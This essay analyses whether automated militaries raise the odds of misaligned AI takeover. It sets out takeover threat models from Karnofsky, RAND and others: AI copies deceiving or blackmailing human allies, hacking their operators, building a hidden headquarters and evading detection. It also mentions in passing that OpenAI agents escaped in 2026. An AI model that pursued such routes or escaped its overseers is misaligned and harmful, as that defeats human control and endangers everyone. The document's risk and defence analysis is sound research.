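A means is *necessary* if takeover can't happen without it, and *sufficient* if having it guarantees takeover. A means can also *raise the odds* of takeover without being either, as a getaway car helps a bank robbery succeed.

Let A be the event that a misaligned system controls an automated military, and T the event that it takes over. P(T | A) is the probability of T given A. Control of the military is necessary if P(T | not A) = 0 and sufficient if P(T | A) = 1. It raises the odds if

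P(T | A) > P(T | not A).

The fifth premise requires only that control of the military raises the odds, by enough to be worth worrying about.

Control of automated weapons is not always sufficient for takeover, since a robot guard with 5 per cent of an army's strength would lose to any determined opposition. It is not obviously necessary either. The first premise requires a system to have physical means, but these could also be hired guards, or drones from a factory it had bought. Showing that takeover is possible without automated armed forces therefore does not refute the argument.

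### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for civilian routes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. He asks whether AI systems could do this if they worked together, leaving aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems no cleverer than skilled people would be enough, because there could be so many of them. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. For illustration, he assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for

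10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

These figures come from rough estimates for a human-level system in about 2036, so they may be wrong by a large factor. A large population of fast-thinking AIs would also have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to produce what they need, as humans do.

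Most of the copies' servers would be in a few places, and people who understood the threat could attack those places or cut their power. Karnofsky therefore thinks the copies would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment.

To get a headquarters, AI systems might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of good treatment after the takeover. The allies would use the systems' inventions and trading strategies to make money, then rent servers and buy land. Since people would officially own the property, the authorities might not realise what it was for. Alternatively, the systems could hack the company that runs them, so that its staff saw useful work while the servers did something else. A headquarters could expand until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small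 countries today.

Karnofsky expects AI to eventually operate military drones and aircraft, but says this "isn't strictly necessary for the situation to be risky". If AIs did control such weapons, they could easily defend some territory, or make a deal with a government for help defending it. Drones would therefore help at the most vulnerable stage of the takeover he describes, when the AIs' headquarters is big enough to attract attention but can't yet protect itself.

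He also considers a world that runs very few AI systems. That might be no safer, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto hacked or rented servers and would face little competition for them.

The details, which Karnofsky calls speculative, depend heavily on the AI systems cooperating with one another. He accepts that competing systems might normally keep one another in check, but replies that this doesn't help if they all side against people. His argument shows that an AI system's weapons need not come from a national army, but not that weapons are unnecessary, because the systems in his story spend much of their effort getting them.

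### Other civilian routes

Civilian robots and factories could supply physical force directly. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. In their scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones are used to attack the Los Angeles ports. Such an attack could also hinder troop deployment. If robots had taken over repair work as well, few trained people might be left to restore services.

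RAND rehearsed a crisis of this kind in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*. Participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and advised the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. One of the main difficulties was working out who was behind the attack. A government that guessed wrong might use its army against another country while the AI system carried on.

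Pathogens could kill or weaken the people who would resist a takeover, as they do in the ending of *AI 2027*. But they would also kill the people who keep the AI's computers running, and an outbreak would not give the AI control of infrastructure such as power stations.

An AI could persuade people to hand over power or stop defending themselves. This needs no force at first, but people can change their minds.

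*Gradual economic dependence* would not at first require AI systems to plot a takeover. Companies, banks and utilities might come to rely on them until switching them off would do more harm than any government could accept. Even then, it would be unclear whether the systems had taken over or had only become indispensable. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* does not count it as takeover when AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals.

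According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI could cause humanity to lose control only if it got better at planning ahead, hiding its actions from its overseers, getting into systems that act on the physical world, and keeping people from switching it off. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause such a loss of control, but it came out in February, before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. An army that installs AI gives it access to real-world systems and may make it harder to shut down, but the AI would already have to be good at planning and concealment.

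### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, which is harder than takeover. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American that they doubted the value of the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. They asked whether AI could succeed with any of three existing threats, not whether it would try.

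The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's main findings:

| Scenario | What AI would have to do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Get a role in launch decisions, deceive those who make them, or seize control of the weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Start a pandemic, then reach and kill isolated survivors | Not possible to rule out |
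| Geoengineering | Secretly make and release huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear |

The team relied mostly on arithmetic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even nuclear strikes on the places with the most flammable material would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The geoengineering scenario would require a few hundred million tonnes of gas, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The team added that combining methods could be worse, since a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres.

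Scientific American introduced Vermeer's article with the line that wiping out humanity "wouldn't be that easy". That fits the nuclear finding, but the report is less reassuring than this line because it calls geoengineering a "potential falsification" of the team's hypothesis.

The team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
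- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection.

Military automation could give an AI control of physical systems. It could also help the AI run without people if armies also automated repair and supply. It wouldn't give the AI a hostile objective, and it would help the AI deceive people mainly by putting it in a position where officers trusted it.

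Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

### Why takeover is easier than extinction

The main published criticism came the following month from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in this way could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone, by any method.

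This is a good objection to using RAND's study as evidence that takeover is hard. But the Dutch example also supports taking military automation seriously. The Germans had already spent four days invading the country, and they threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Without an army on the ground, the same bombing would probably have achieved much less. The occupation was also reversible, since Allied armies ended it in 1945. To keep control permanently, an AI system would have to deal with any rescuers as well as the people it had defeated.

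The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and argues that an AI could hire people to do what RAND expected robots to do. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, that critics should name a tool RAND missed, and that switching from extinction to loss of control "moves the goalpost". The reader is right that RAND's question was about extinction, but loss of control matters more for takeover.

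Extinction is only one of the things that might follow a takeover. Redwood Research guesses that, if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. In the other cases about 35 per cent of people would die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The notes are, by their own description, low-effort and very speculative. They assume that the AI systems would quite probably care at least slightly about keeping people alive. One reader put the chance of that at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would imply many more deaths.

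The same notes suggest that weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because they would have more trouble gaining power otherwise. If so, a system with an obedient robot army might be more likely to take over than one without, but kill fewer people in the process.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also concentrates on the worst case, covering events that kill all or almost all humans. By contrast, popular estimates of the chance of "doom" may refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control, as Axios points out. They are therefore of little use for estimating how often civilian routes to takeover would succeed.

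### What the military route adds

If civilian routes succeed with probability *c* and the military route independently with probability *m*, the chance of takeover is

c + m(1 − c),

so military automation adds m(1 − c).

With *m* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.3, automation nearly doubles the total, from 0.30 to 0.58. With *c* at 0.9, it raises the total only from 0.90 to 0.94. In that case, a defence ministry that refused to automate would have made a large sacrifice for a small reduction in risk.

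However, a more capable system would probably do better on both routes, so keeping *m* fixed is unrealistic. The next table uses invented figures for three levels of ability.

| System's ability | *c* | *m* | Added by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Very high | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The military route matters most for moderately capable systems, because a weak system couldn't exploit an automated army and a very strong one would seldom need to. A moderately capable system might be able to mislead a general staff that had already given it control of the drones, but be unable to build a secret industry from nothing.

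The civilian and military routes are unlikely to be independent either, because hacking and deception help with both. If the military route would work whenever the civilian ones would, then with *c* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.4, automation would add only 0.1. If it would work only when the civilian ones failed, automation would add the full 0.4. The first case seems closer to the truth, so the figure of 0.28, which assumes independence, is probably too high.

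### Time, resistance and holding power

The formula treats takeover as a single attempt and assumes that automation leaves *c* unchanged. Both simplifications can make the military route look less important than it is.

Automation may make takeover possible earlier. The AI systems Karnofsky describes need time to recruit allies, buy land and build weapons, while an army already has weapons and bases. Suppose civilian routes will become workable in six years, automation would open a military route in four, and researchers have a 15 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable way to detect hidden goals. The chance that they still haven't found one when takeover becomes possible is 0.85^6, or about 38 per cent, without automation and 0.85^4, or about 52 per cent, with it. Automation would therefore make the world less safe even if civilian routes were certain to work eventually.

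Automation may also *disarm the people who would resist* a civilian takeover. The obvious response to the headquarters Karnofsky describes is to send soldiers, but they may not arrive if the army depends on the same AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines more extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world, including shutting down the global internet, deploying specialised AI tools, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. Producing such a pulse over a large area would normally require a nuclear explosion, so a government would need missile forces that still obeyed it.

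In the formula, disarming the opposition raises *c*. If *c* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and *m* is still 0.4, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.7. Automation then adds 0.4 instead of 0.28, and half of that 0.4 comes from the higher *c*.

An automated force could also help a system hold power after taking it. People can freeze a bank account, stop believing a lie or retake a power station. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance each month of reversing a takeover if the system has no army, and 1 per cent if it has one. After two years, the system would still be in power in about 29 per cent of cases without an army and 79 per cent with one.

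This last reply is a strong reason to think a system would need physical force for a long time, but a weaker reason to think that force would have to come from the military. Armed civilian robots might provide it, and so might human police who thought they were serving an ordinary president.

### Superintelligence and automated defences

The usual counter-reply is that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, would not need human weapons. In the formula, its *c* would be close to 1. The AI researcher Abram Demski makes a version of this point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of.

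That is plausible, but hard to turn into a value for *c*. An unknown plan would still take time and materials, and people might interrupt it. The counter-reply also has little bearing on the less capable systems that would come first. If one of those can take over with the army's help, it does not matter that a later superintelligence could have done so without the army.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the post that started this discussion, argues that even very advanced AI could meet serious resistance. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold,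 enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expects that AI will eventually let programmers find nearly all the serious flaws in critical software before release, and thinks people could use AI loyal to them to resist manipulation. Such defences would not have to be perfect, because an already powerful system might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

Buterin's defences would work only if no single AI controls all the forces that provide physical security, can hack every country's defences at once, or dominates public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. The army matters to the first condition because town police with their own anti-drone equipment might stop a few hijacked delivery robots, but they could hardly hold out against a national army under hostile control. Buterin also worries that political pressure will tie a dominant AI closely to the military,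 which he thinks would make many alignment methods less likely to work.

Kokotajlo replies that in *AI 2027* nobody knows how to make AI loyal to anyone, and that the misaligned systems would build most of the defences themselves. The systems could conspicuously fund many useful projects while neglecting the few that might stop them. Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts to list promising defences independently. If the AI missed a good idea the experts had found, this would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what the omission meant.

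They also disagree about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still help. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too far. Davidson thinks it might be fine, since both the defences and the takeover would depend on physical construction that takes years. Davidson seems right about factories and air filters, though six months could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software.

Several misaligned systems might be no easier to resist than one. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expects that they would join forces and divide the gains. Someone else suggested that one system might offer to defeat the others on humanity's behalf in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal. If people still controlled an army, they would at least have something to bargain with.

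Military automation could itself be one of the defences. If automated air defences or network monitoring lowered the chance that civilian routes succeed from *c* to *d*, automation would reduce the overall risk as long as

d + m(1 − d) < c.

With *c* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.4, this means bringing the civilian chance below about 0.83, which good defences might do. With *c* at 0.3 and *m* unchanged, no defence would be enough, because the military route alone would be more dangerous than the civilian ones had been. If better security cut *m* to 0.1, the civilian chance would have to fall below about 0.22.

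An army can therefore do the most good by choosing defences that would be of little use to a system that captured them. A captured drone-detection sensor can hide an attack but can't carry one out, whereas captured interceptor drones could shoot down the aircraft that people sent to stop the takeover. Buterin similarly prefers protections spread across society to a central force that hunts for threats, because a powerful AI could turn that force against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo answers that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour, and that some threats may leave no alternative.
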